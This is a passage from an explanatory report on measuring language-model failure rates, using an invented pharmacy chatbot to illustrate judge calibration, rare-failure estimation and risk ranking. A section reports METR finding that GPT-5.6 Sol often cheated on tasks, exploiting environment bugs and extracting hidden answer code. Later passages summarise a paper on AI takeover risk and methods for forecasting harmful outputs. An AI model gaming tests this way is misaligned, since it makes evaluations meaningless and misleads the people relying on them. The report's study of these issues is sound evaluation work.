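Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, recommended a remedy from the social sciences, clustered standard errors. A cluster is a group of related results, such as questions about the same passage, translations of one question, or repeated answers to it. The formula adds a term to the ordinary standard error:

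SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here s_ic is the score of result i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average of all scores. For every pair of results within a cluster, the formula multiplies their differences from the average. If results in a cluster tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

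Suppose 30 of the 3,000 pharmacy tests fail, a rate of 1%. The ordinary standard error is 0.18 percentage points. If the 30 failures all come from three questions that failed every time, the clustered standard error is 0.57 points, the same as for 300 single tests. With only three failing questions, an exact interval for three failures in 300, about 0.2% to 2.9%, is a better measure of the uncertainty.

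The effect can be just as large in practice. Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on published benchmarks. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one. It was 1.88 times as large on 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. Anthropic warns that researchers who ignore clusters may find a difference between models when none exists.

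In a second simulation, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are still too small when there are few clusters. They are also zero when no run fails, so they can't measure the uncertainty that remains. In that case it's safest to use the number of clusters, instead of the number of runs, as the sample size.

Repeated runs have some value. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's varying answers to the same question. More runs shrink only the second part. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. So for the same money, new questions are more useful than further runs of old ones, unless the analyst is investigating one particular complaint.

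Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero instead of repeating runs. On true-or-false questions with the same spread of difficulty, a single run at zero has as much variance as a single run at the normal setting, and repeating the run at zero doesn't reduce it.

### Comparing two versions on the same questions

A company that wants to know whether a change helped should run the old and new versions on the same questions and look at each question's pair of results. Hard questions tend to be hard for both versions, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

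SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 SE_A SE_B × correlation )

Suppose the pharmacy's old instructions fail on 40 of 1,000 test questions and the new ones on 25. If the analyst treats these as two separate samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, which is inconclusive. But 22 questions failed under both versions, 18 only under the old and 3 only under the new. If the change had made no difference, the 21 questions that failed under only one version would have divided about evenly. A split as uneven as 18 to 3 would then happen less than twice in 1,000 tries, so the new instructions almost certainly helped on questions like these.

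*evalci* (2026), which presents free software for these calculations, describes all of the software's routines as decades old. It also notes that the scores from two runs of the same model, with the usual random sampling, can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

### How far judges agree

The calculations so far depend on knowing which runs failed. When a short program can't check a rule, a judge has to decide whether a run broke it. Pharmacists can read a few hundred conversations, and companies commonly use another language model to judge the rest.

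The simplest way to check a judge is to count how often it agrees with a pharmacist, and this can be very misleading when failures are rare. If 2% of conversations are failures, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the pharmacist 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Like Fleiss' kappa, its version for more than two judges, it runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Here are three invented judges, each of which marks 1,000 conversations containing 20 real failures:

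| Judge | Real failures flagged | False flags | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 99% | 0.66 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 98% | 0.66 |

Kappa shows that A is a poor judge, but it can't separate B from C. The pharmacy would much prefer C, which makes a pharmacist read 20 conversations unnecessarily, to B, which misses half of the dangerous ones. An analyst therefore needs both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags (50% for B, 100% for C). Specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it does not flag (100% for B, 98% for C).

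Judges can also agree and still be wrong, because two models may share a blind spot. Some disagreement comes from ambiguity in the rule, which a better judge can't fix. Reid and colleagues treat consistency as only one part of an assessment's validity, along with whether the assessment measures what it claims to measure and whether its results match real-world outcomes.

### What a model judge can miss

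Researchers have documented several biases in model judges, such as favouring an answer for its position, length or resemblance to the judge's own writing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found a problem that would matter more to the invented pharmacy. They examined their own company's food-ordering chatbot for a Singapore coffee brand. A model judge scored test conversations, and a separate automatic check, the gate, decided whether each one passed. People then read the full transcripts.

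In one batch, the readers found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while the readers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge did better with mistakes visible in a single reply, such as a made-up statistic or an answer in the wrong language, but did badly with mistakes that depended on earlier messages. In one test, a customer whose basket might contain milk mentioned a dairy allergy and confirmed the order in the same message. The paracetamol hazard at the invented pharmacy can also depend on a product that the customer named many messages earlier.

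The judge did report defects like these. Across 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the basket or confirming an order. But its form had only three headings: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores; it failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a breach of one of a few fixed checks. Zhang, Wang and Lei studied one product with simulated customers, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. It would still be an obvious precaution for the pharmacy to check that its judge's form has a heading for every hazard on the list, and that someone or something acts on what the judge records.

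### Correcting the count

If the analyst knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can correct its count. Let p be the true failure rate and q the share of conversations that the judge flags. The flags consist of real failures that it catches and acceptable conversations that it flags by mistake:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

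In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Several recent papers apply it to model judges, and one of them, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), uses it to estimate failure rates.

Suppose that the pharmacy's judge flags 2% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. Then p = 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 conversations, the numbers would be:

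| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 101 | 11 | 112 |
| Acceptable conversations | 99 | 9,789 | 9,888 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The raw count gives a failure rate nearly twice the true one, and about half of the flags are false, even though the judge is right about 99% of acceptable conversations. Acceptable conversations are so common that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces as many flags as all the real failures do.

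The corrected figure depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. Suppose the pharmacists labelled 500 conversations as acceptable and the judge wrongly flagged five of them. The exact 95% interval for its false-flag rate is 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected failure rate would be about 1.9% at the low end of that interval and zero at the high end, where false flags alone would more than account for the 2%.

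*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. In the paper's simulations, intervals from the raw judge scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. The variance formula has one part for the number of conversations judged and one for each of the two sets that people labelled. In the pharmacy's case, with 100,000 judged conversations and labels for 500 acceptable ones and 100 failures, about 98% of the variance comes from the 500 acceptable ones. Judging another million conversations would therefore barely reduce the margin of error, but labelling another 1,500 acceptable ones would roughly halve it.

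*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of comments on scientific papers, gives a real example of calibration. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two comments made the same point. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval for the corrected rate, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers rather than single pairs, because comments on the same paper form a cluster. This calibration set may be adequate when similar pairs are common. It would be useless for the pharmacy, because three mistakes in 94 is a false-flag rate of 3.2%, almost three times the failure rate the pharmacy wants to measure.

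Since people have to label conversations anyway, they could estimate the failure rate from those labels alone, without the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when that is better. They tested seven model judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and for all seven the human labels alone gave a more precise estimate. On an easier benchmark, using the judge was more precise. By their formula, if the pharmacists have time to read 1,000 random conversations, using those readings to calibrate the pharmacy's invented judge gives a margin of error about 11% wider than using them directly.

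The judge is still useful for finding failures. A pharmacist who reads the 200 flagged conversations will find about 101 real failures, compared with about two in 200 random conversations.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. A judge that guesses at random has a J of zero, and as J approaches zero, small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result. If the judge flags nothing, as the ordering chatbot's gate did, the correction can't recover the true rate, because the number of flags is zero whether the judge missed ten failures or a thousand.

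J can also differ between the models under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large marked two small models' answers to biology questions, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3. Applying one calibration to both models in this comparison could produce a confident result that ranked the better model as worse. So when the pharmacy's supplier replaces the model, the pharmacists need to label a fresh sample before they compare the old and new failure rates.

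Fiedler often got steadier results from a different method, which takes the failure rate among the human-labelled conversations and adjusts it for any difference between the judge's flag rate on all conversations and its flag rate on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues object that this method becomes biased if the labelled set has a different failure rate from the full set. Their preferred correction avoids that bias, but only if the judge is equally likely to flag every real failure, whatever its kind and whichever model produced it. That condition did not hold in Fiedler's biology results or for the ordering chatbot, whose judge handled errors in a single message better than errors spread over several.

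For the pharmacy, a random sample of the current assistant's own conversations would satisfy both sides. But 1,000 random conversations would contain only about 11 failures, too few to estimate sensitivity well. The testers will be tempted to add failures they already know about, and those are likely to be the kinds that are easy to spot.

### One model, three scores

People can agree about what happened in a run but disagree about how to score it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids, and GPT-5.6 Sol did this often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code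 that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
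| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

An interval accounts for chance variation under a chosen scoring rule, but not for the choice of rule. The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest and lies far outside the lowest figure's interval. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Discarding the disputed runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. Counting cheating as failure gives a fairly clear measure of what the model achieves within the rules. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, and the score also depends on how much of the cheating METR detected. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not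 far ahead of other leading models.

The invented pharmacy has to make a similar choice about referrals. Suppose that in 1,000 dosing tests the assistant gives 900 correct doses and 10 wrong ones, and refers the other 90 questions to a pharmacist. The failure rate is 1% if a referral counts as a success, 1.1% if the testers leave referrals out, and 10% if a referral counts as a failure. A referral is a success if the testers are measuring the hazard of a wrong dose instruction, but a failure if a manager wants to know how many questions the assistant can handle alone. The testers should write down which question they are asking before the first run, because once they have the results they will know which rate looks best.

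## From a test result to the number of failures in mass use

Once the testers at the invented pharmacy have settled what counts as a failure, they can turn a failure rate into a number of conversations by multiplying. For 2 million conversations a month, the rule of three gives the number of clean tests that each claim would need:

| Highest likely failure rate | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one in a month | Clean tests needed |
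|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 a month | Almost 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 a month | Almost 100% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 2 million | 1 a month | 63% | 6 million |
| 1 in 24 million | 1 a year | 8% | 72 million |

If failures average one a month, the chance of at least one in a given month is 63%, as the third row shows, because some months have several and others have none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes a small mistake on this point in a footnote, which treats an average of one harmful output a day as a guarantee of at least one every day.

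Six million tests are enough only if they produce no failures, are independent and are representative. Repeated runs of the same question provide less evidence than runs of different questions, and the mix of questions has to match what customers will ask. Somebody also has to confirm that there were no failures. The hypothetical judge from the previous section wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations, so it would flag about 60,000 of the six million. A pharmacist who spent a minute reviewing each one would need 1,000 hours.

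The failure rate also applies only to the kind of conversation that was tested. If the testers asked only dosing questions, and one conversation in five is about doses, the 0.1% bound applies to 400,000 conversations a month and allows up to 400 failures among them. The test doesn't measure the failure rate in the other 1.6 million.

### Multiplying impact by likelihood

Microsoft's post on threat modelling argues that the usual way to rank risks, multiplying impact by likelihood, doesn't work for massively scaled systems. A failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product. Its tiny likelihood still gives it a low score, even if its impact is severe, which creates "false comfort" and pressure to dismiss the risk. Microsoft would set priority by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the response. People can review rare but severe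 failures, while frequent ones need automated controls.

The multiplication itself isn't at fault, though. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the standard formula for total risk:

R = Σ f_i c_i

Here f_i is the number of times a year that event i is expected to happen, and c_i is the consequence each time. Because f_i is a yearly figure, it already includes the volume of use. A failure in one conversation in a million has an f_i of 24 at the invented pharmacy and 365,000 at a company with a billion conversations a day. Writing "one in a million" in place of the yearly figure gives false comfort. Engineers in older industries prevent this by stating every risk over a fixed period, typically a year. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* recommends this convention. Its author is a former ExxonMobil engineer writing in a personal capacity,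 and MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

Part of Microsoft's objection still holds after this correction. The pharmacy knows without testing that an overdose can kill, but it can only estimate very roughly how often its assistant will cause one. Multiplying impact by such an uncertain frequency gives an uncertain result, and a manager under pressure to launch may choose the convenient end of the range. Ranking by impact at least relies on the better-known number.

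A single total can also obscure the kinds of harm it includes. Ten thousand wrong refunds of £50 cost £500,000, and an analyst who put a price on a life could compare that sum with a death. The ExxonMobil engineer writes that industry typically doesn't price safety risks this way and instead sorts them into broad categories. So Microsoft is criticising a practice that risk analysts already avoid in some of the cases Microsoft worries about most.

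Dividing a correct yearly figure by the number of customers can be misleadingly reassuring, because it makes the risk look small without reducing the number of people harmed. Suppose the invented pharmacy has a million customers and its assistant causes one death a year. Each customer's yearly risk is one in a million, which by the engineer's rough figure is about a hundredth of the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash.

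Microsoft's alternative doesn't rank severe hazards against each other. Suppose the pharmacy has 40 hazards that could kill someone and enough staff to work on five this quarter. One of the 40 occurs in one conversation in 10,000, or 200 times a month. Another occurs in one in 100 million, or about once in four years. Both have the same impact, but it would make little sense to start with the second. The pharmacy could sensibly use impact to decide which hazards must stay on the list, and the expected number of occurrences per month to decide which to tackle first.

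### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

Few companies publish figures that allow outsiders to do this sort of conversion. An exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how many users show signs of serious mental distress. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which worked out the numbers of people:

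| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the figures in the last column can't be added together. The two shares in the middle row also use different definitions, since the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts and the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent.

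The figures count people who may need a careful answer, but don't show how many got a bad one or whether ChatGPT contributed to their distress. The figures are also sensitive to detection errors, because false flags can outnumber real cases of anything this rare. If OpenAI's detection method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, the false flags alone would come to about 0.1% of users, more than the entire 0.07%. OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially.

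To count bad answers, one would need to know what share of these conversations ChatGPT handles badly. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its rules by 65% to 80%, but didn't give the rate itself. It did report that the new model complied with the rules in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The remaining 9% doesn't imply that ChatGPT answers 108,000 of the 1.2 million people badly each week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and states that the error rates don't represent average use.

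Experts also did not always agree on which answers were bad. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers, and their agreement on whether an answer was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%. If they had marked half the answers as undesirable, two people guessing would have agreed 50% of the time, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. This much disagreement matters a great deal when estimating the number of bad answers, even though it matters little when one model is far better than another.

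OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) has since reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than a billion in September. If the earlier percentages still held, a billion users would include 700,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning. Growth also offsets part of the improvement, because with a quarter more users, a 65% cut in the rate of bad answers reduces their number by 56%.

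The newer evidence on answers is mostly from simulations. In OpenAI's own tests on long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses, against 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. It found in August 2026 that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% of them emergencies. Its developers warn that the mix of topics doesn't reflect how often they come up in ChatGPT, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone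 a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. We therefore can't multiply a failure rate on that benchmark by a billion users to estimate the number of failures either.

### The limits of testing

Software engineers worked out decades ago why tests can't establish very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, covers flight-control software, for which a typical target is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000. Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and concluded that these don't remove the need for enormous amounts of testing.

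Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record lets one expect. If a system has run for some period without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is only about 50%. A version for conversations assumes that, before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After n clean tests,

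chance that the next m conversations are all clean = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 clean tests, the invented pharmacy has a 0.15% chance of getting through a month's 2 million conversations without a failure. The chance rises to 50% after 2 million clean tests, 75% after 6 million and 95% after 38 million. A different starting assumption would change these figures. Someone with good reason to think the assistant is reliable could start from a more favourable assumption, but would then be relying on that reason more than on the tests.

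Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could confirm that software was extremely reliable before putting it into service. They didn't claim that such software was impossible.

Testing time is less of a problem for chatbots than for flight software, which has to run through real or simulated flights. The pharmacy can hold thousands of test conversations at once. If each conversation cost a penny, an invented price, 6 million would cost £60,000, which a large company could afford. It is harder to mark the results and make the questions representative.

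If the pharmacy left the testing to its customers, it would learn about only some of the failures, even though three months of service produce 6 million realistic conversations. MIRI's engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre, which don't become apparent in normal operation. A customer who takes too much paracetamol for a week and feels sick may blame the flu. Three months without a complaint are therefore much weaker evidence than 6 million clean tests.

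### Extrapolating from a small sample

A possible way round the limit is to extract more information from each test. An ordinary test records only whether an answer was good or bad. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate how likely each question is to produce a bad answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and use the worst questions in a small sample to forecast the worst in a much larger one. Their method has five steps:

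1. Draw a sample of questions, say 1,000, from the same source as the questions that users will ask.
2. For each question, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can mean sampling many answers or, if the behaviour is one exact sentence, calculating its probability from the probabilities of its tokens.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
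4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of questions that score at least ψ. In a sample of 1,000, the ten highest run from the top 1% to the top 0.1%.
5. Extend the line to a larger n, read off ψ, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as major floods and record temperatures. In many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of a few standard patterns, and under one of those patterns these scores fall roughly on a line.

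Say that the invented pharmacy tests 1,000 wordings of dosing questions. The wording at the edge of the top 1% produces a wrong dose once in 10,000 runs, and the worst of all does so once in 1,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line it shrinks by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in the number of wordings:

| Number of wordings | Worst wording's chance of a wrong dose |
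|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 (forecast) |
| 1 million | 1 in 18 (forecast) |

If the pharmacy had run each of its 1,000 wordings once, it would probably never have seen a wrong dose. Yet if the line holds, some customer will use a wording that produces a wrong dose one time in 18. Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one bad answer by drawing a probability of failure, p_i, for every future question. They use measured values for ordinary questions and the line for extreme ones, then calculate 1 − Π(1 − p_i).

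The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mainly with generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the worst.

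The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. These errors matter less than their size suggests, because most of the experiments measured the chance of one exact sentence. That chance can be so small that a forecast is wrong by a factor of 1,000 even though both the forecast and the true value are negligible. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers and searched them for a telltale word, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

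The method only works if deployment resembles the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when they don't. The pharmacy's questions will certainly shift. In a bad flu winter, the share of customers who combine paracetamol tablets with a hot lemon drink might rise from 1% to 5%, and failures from that cause would rise fivefold even though the assistant hadn't changed. The assumption fits even less well when an attacker keeps trying new tricks. The pharmacy would also have to extrapolate further than the experiments did. They extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, and going from 1,000 tests to even one month's 2 million conversations is a factor of 2,000.

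Estimating p for each question takes many answers when bad ones are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from this unsafe version, and weight each one by how likely the original model is to write it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500, and each is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original. The estimate is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers. In their experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

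Testing each request only once can miss harmful answers that appear when the request is repeated. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 forbidden requests when it answered each once with random sampling turned off. When it answered each 10,000 times with sampling turned on, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording had an even larger effect. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% when another model paraphrased the question. A forecast therefore depends heavily on which wordings the testers include.

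Angell and colleagues predicted the worst cases among unseen paraphrases quite accurately. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could appear both in the sample and among the "unseen" ones. This made the task easier than predicting what new customers will ask. Their method also needs access to the model's parameters, so the pharmacy's supplier could use it but the pharmacy couldn't.

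### One model behind many products

Multiplying a failure rate by a volume gives an average, but two services with the same average can have very different bad months. For example, 100 online pharmacies might each have a 1% chance of developing a serious dosing flaw in any month. If they all use different software and their flaws are independent, one pharmacy a month is affected on average, and the chance that ten or more are affected in the same month is less than one in a million. If they all rent the same model and the flaw is in the model, the average is still one pharmacy a month, but on average all 100 are affected in one month out of every 100, and none are affected in the other 99.

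This is a weakness of ranking risks by expected harm, and stating likelihood per month doesn't fix it. A poisons helpline that can handle a few extra calls every month can't handle a hundred times as many in one week. The usual fallbacks may fail at the same time, since a customer who doubts the pharmacy's answer may check it with another company's chatbot that runs on the same model.

Using different models reduces this dependence, but probably by less than one would hope. Butler and Finelli doubted that separately written versions of a program fail independently, and an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986 supports them. Its 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so there is reason to expect that they also tend to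 fail on the same inputs.

Before relying on a second model as a check, the pharmacy can give both models the same 10,000 questions and count the questions that both get wrong. If each model gets 100 wrong and 40 of those are the same questions, the second model correctly answers only 60% of the questions that the first one got wrong.

A shared model also has an advantage. If one pharmacy finds a flaw, the other 99 can learn of it, and the supplier can correct it for all of them at once. That depends on the pharmacy reporting the flaw to the supplier, and the supplier telling its other clients.

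### Whether to put numbers on the risk at all

Some risk analysts would rather not estimate probabilities for language models. Gutfraind and Bier argue that the standard formula needs a complete list of events and a frequency for each, and nobody has either for such a new and complex technology. Attackers also adapt, so a refund trick that can spread through a forum in a day has no stable frequency to estimate.

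Gutfraind and Bier recommend strategies that work without an estimate of how often failures will happen. For example, engineers build lifts to carry more than the stated load, which protects passengers even if nobody has calculated how often a lift will be overcrowded. Other strategies include using several layers of defence, designing systems to fall back to a safe state, and releasing a product in stages. They draw on a catalogue of more than 100 such strategies from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. In an earlier study of a system that answered questions from a knowledge base, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. The study recorded the reviewers' opinions and doesn't establish how much the strategies reduced the risk.

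The best argument for estimating risk numerically is that a decision to launch already implies an estimate. A manager who releases the invented pharmacy assistant has accepted some chance that it will kill a customer, and others can't challenge that figure unless someone writes it down. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that many current assessments don't document their assumptions, so outsiders can't tell when a failed assumption has made the result worthless. They use broad bands because, they concede, new and rare events can't be given precise probabilities. MIRI's engineer objects that no major AI laboratory has published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after its safety measures.

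Broad bands multiply into very broad ones, as a rough calculation for the invented pharmacy shows:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that contain a dangerous wrong dose | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Customers who then take it | 1 in 10 | All |
| Customers who then die | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths a year in 24 million conversations | 0.024, or one in 42 years | 24 |

The pharmacy's estimate runs from one death in 42 years to two a month, but even that wide range is enough to conclude that the model shouldn't be writing doses unchecked. The ExxonMobil engineer puts the highest risk that industry routinely accepts from a single source at very roughly a one in 10,000 chance of one death a year, and the low end of the pharmacy's range is 240 times that. The pharmacy would need a better estimate if its range fell on both sides of that limit, for example from a one in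 a million to a one in 100 chance of a death each year.

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) takes an intermediate position on a far more speculative danger, that AI systems seize control of the world and cause a catastrophe. It expresses this risk as the product of two probabilities: that systems with six abilities, such as hacking and strategic planning, manage to take over, and that their goals would make them do it with catastrophic results. The paper gives no values for these probabilities because the theory behind the model is too uncertain. It compares each ability with what the language models of the time could do, and concludes that they fell well short. This kind of outline shows what would have to change for the danger to grow, without suggesting that anyone has measured it.

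The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gutfraind and Bier concede that probabilities may lead to cheaper protection once there are enough data, and Wisakanto and colleagues don't claim to have such data now. Whether the pharmacy needs a numerical estimate depends largely on what a control costs. It can block second refunds for the same order without knowing how often customers will try to get them, because the block costs almost nothing and honest customers won't notice it. Sending all 400,000 monthly dosing questions to human pharmacists would also prevent wrong doses from the assistant, but at five minutes each, this would take more than 33,000 hours of work a month. Before paying for that, the managers will want at least a rough estimate of how many overdoses it would prevent.

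## Keeping the analysis valid when models and products change quickly

If the hypothetical pharmacy takes five months to estimate how many overdoses its assistant will cause, but changes the assistant every month, its managers will always receive estimates for an outdated version.

### How long an analysis takes

Few companies publish how much time they spend on hazard analysis, but Google's engineers have written and spoken about using STPA on the company's own systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot that Google described in 2021, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google estimated that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

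Google's staff have since described quicker analyses. In a December 2024 article for the computing association USENIX, two employees put the effort at "engineer-weeks" for each of several very complex systems. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* covers the design of a small program that adds road closures to Google Maps. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) analyses a scheme for training Google's staff in generative AI.

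| Subject | Working time | Elapsed time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 pilot | Two engineers, part-time | Five months | Defects linked to at least four major incidents |
| Very complex systems | Engineer-weeks each | Not stated | Hundreds of scenarios in total |
| Road closures program | 27 hours across five engineers | Not stated | Seven design flaws |
| Staff training scheme | About 50 hours | About four months | Better support and reporting for the scheme |

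The two shortest analyses were incomplete. The road closures team examined about 20% of the control structure, and Ram and Holthaus call their work "not exhaustive". Their analysis took four months because participants spent only about an hour a week on it, so a company in a hurry could do the same work in a few weeks. None of the accounts gives a time for analysing a chatbot, and they come from people who promote the method, so the pharmacy can treat them only as a rough guide.

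### Seven weeks in the lead

The top-ranked AI model can change several times during a single risk analysis. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about three times during a five-month analysis.

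The two periods aren't directly comparable, though, because the five months is how long it took to study a system and the seven weeks is how long a model stayed ahead of its rivals. A rival's release doesn't change the pharmacy's assistant. A new leader may also be only slightly better than the last one. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.9 points in seven weeks. That is less than the 2.8-point width of the 90% interval around the score of o1, one of the former leaders.

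The comparison shows that nobody could start a five-month analysis from scratch for each new leading model. A company that always wants the newest model has to reuse most of its old analysis or accept a less thorough one.

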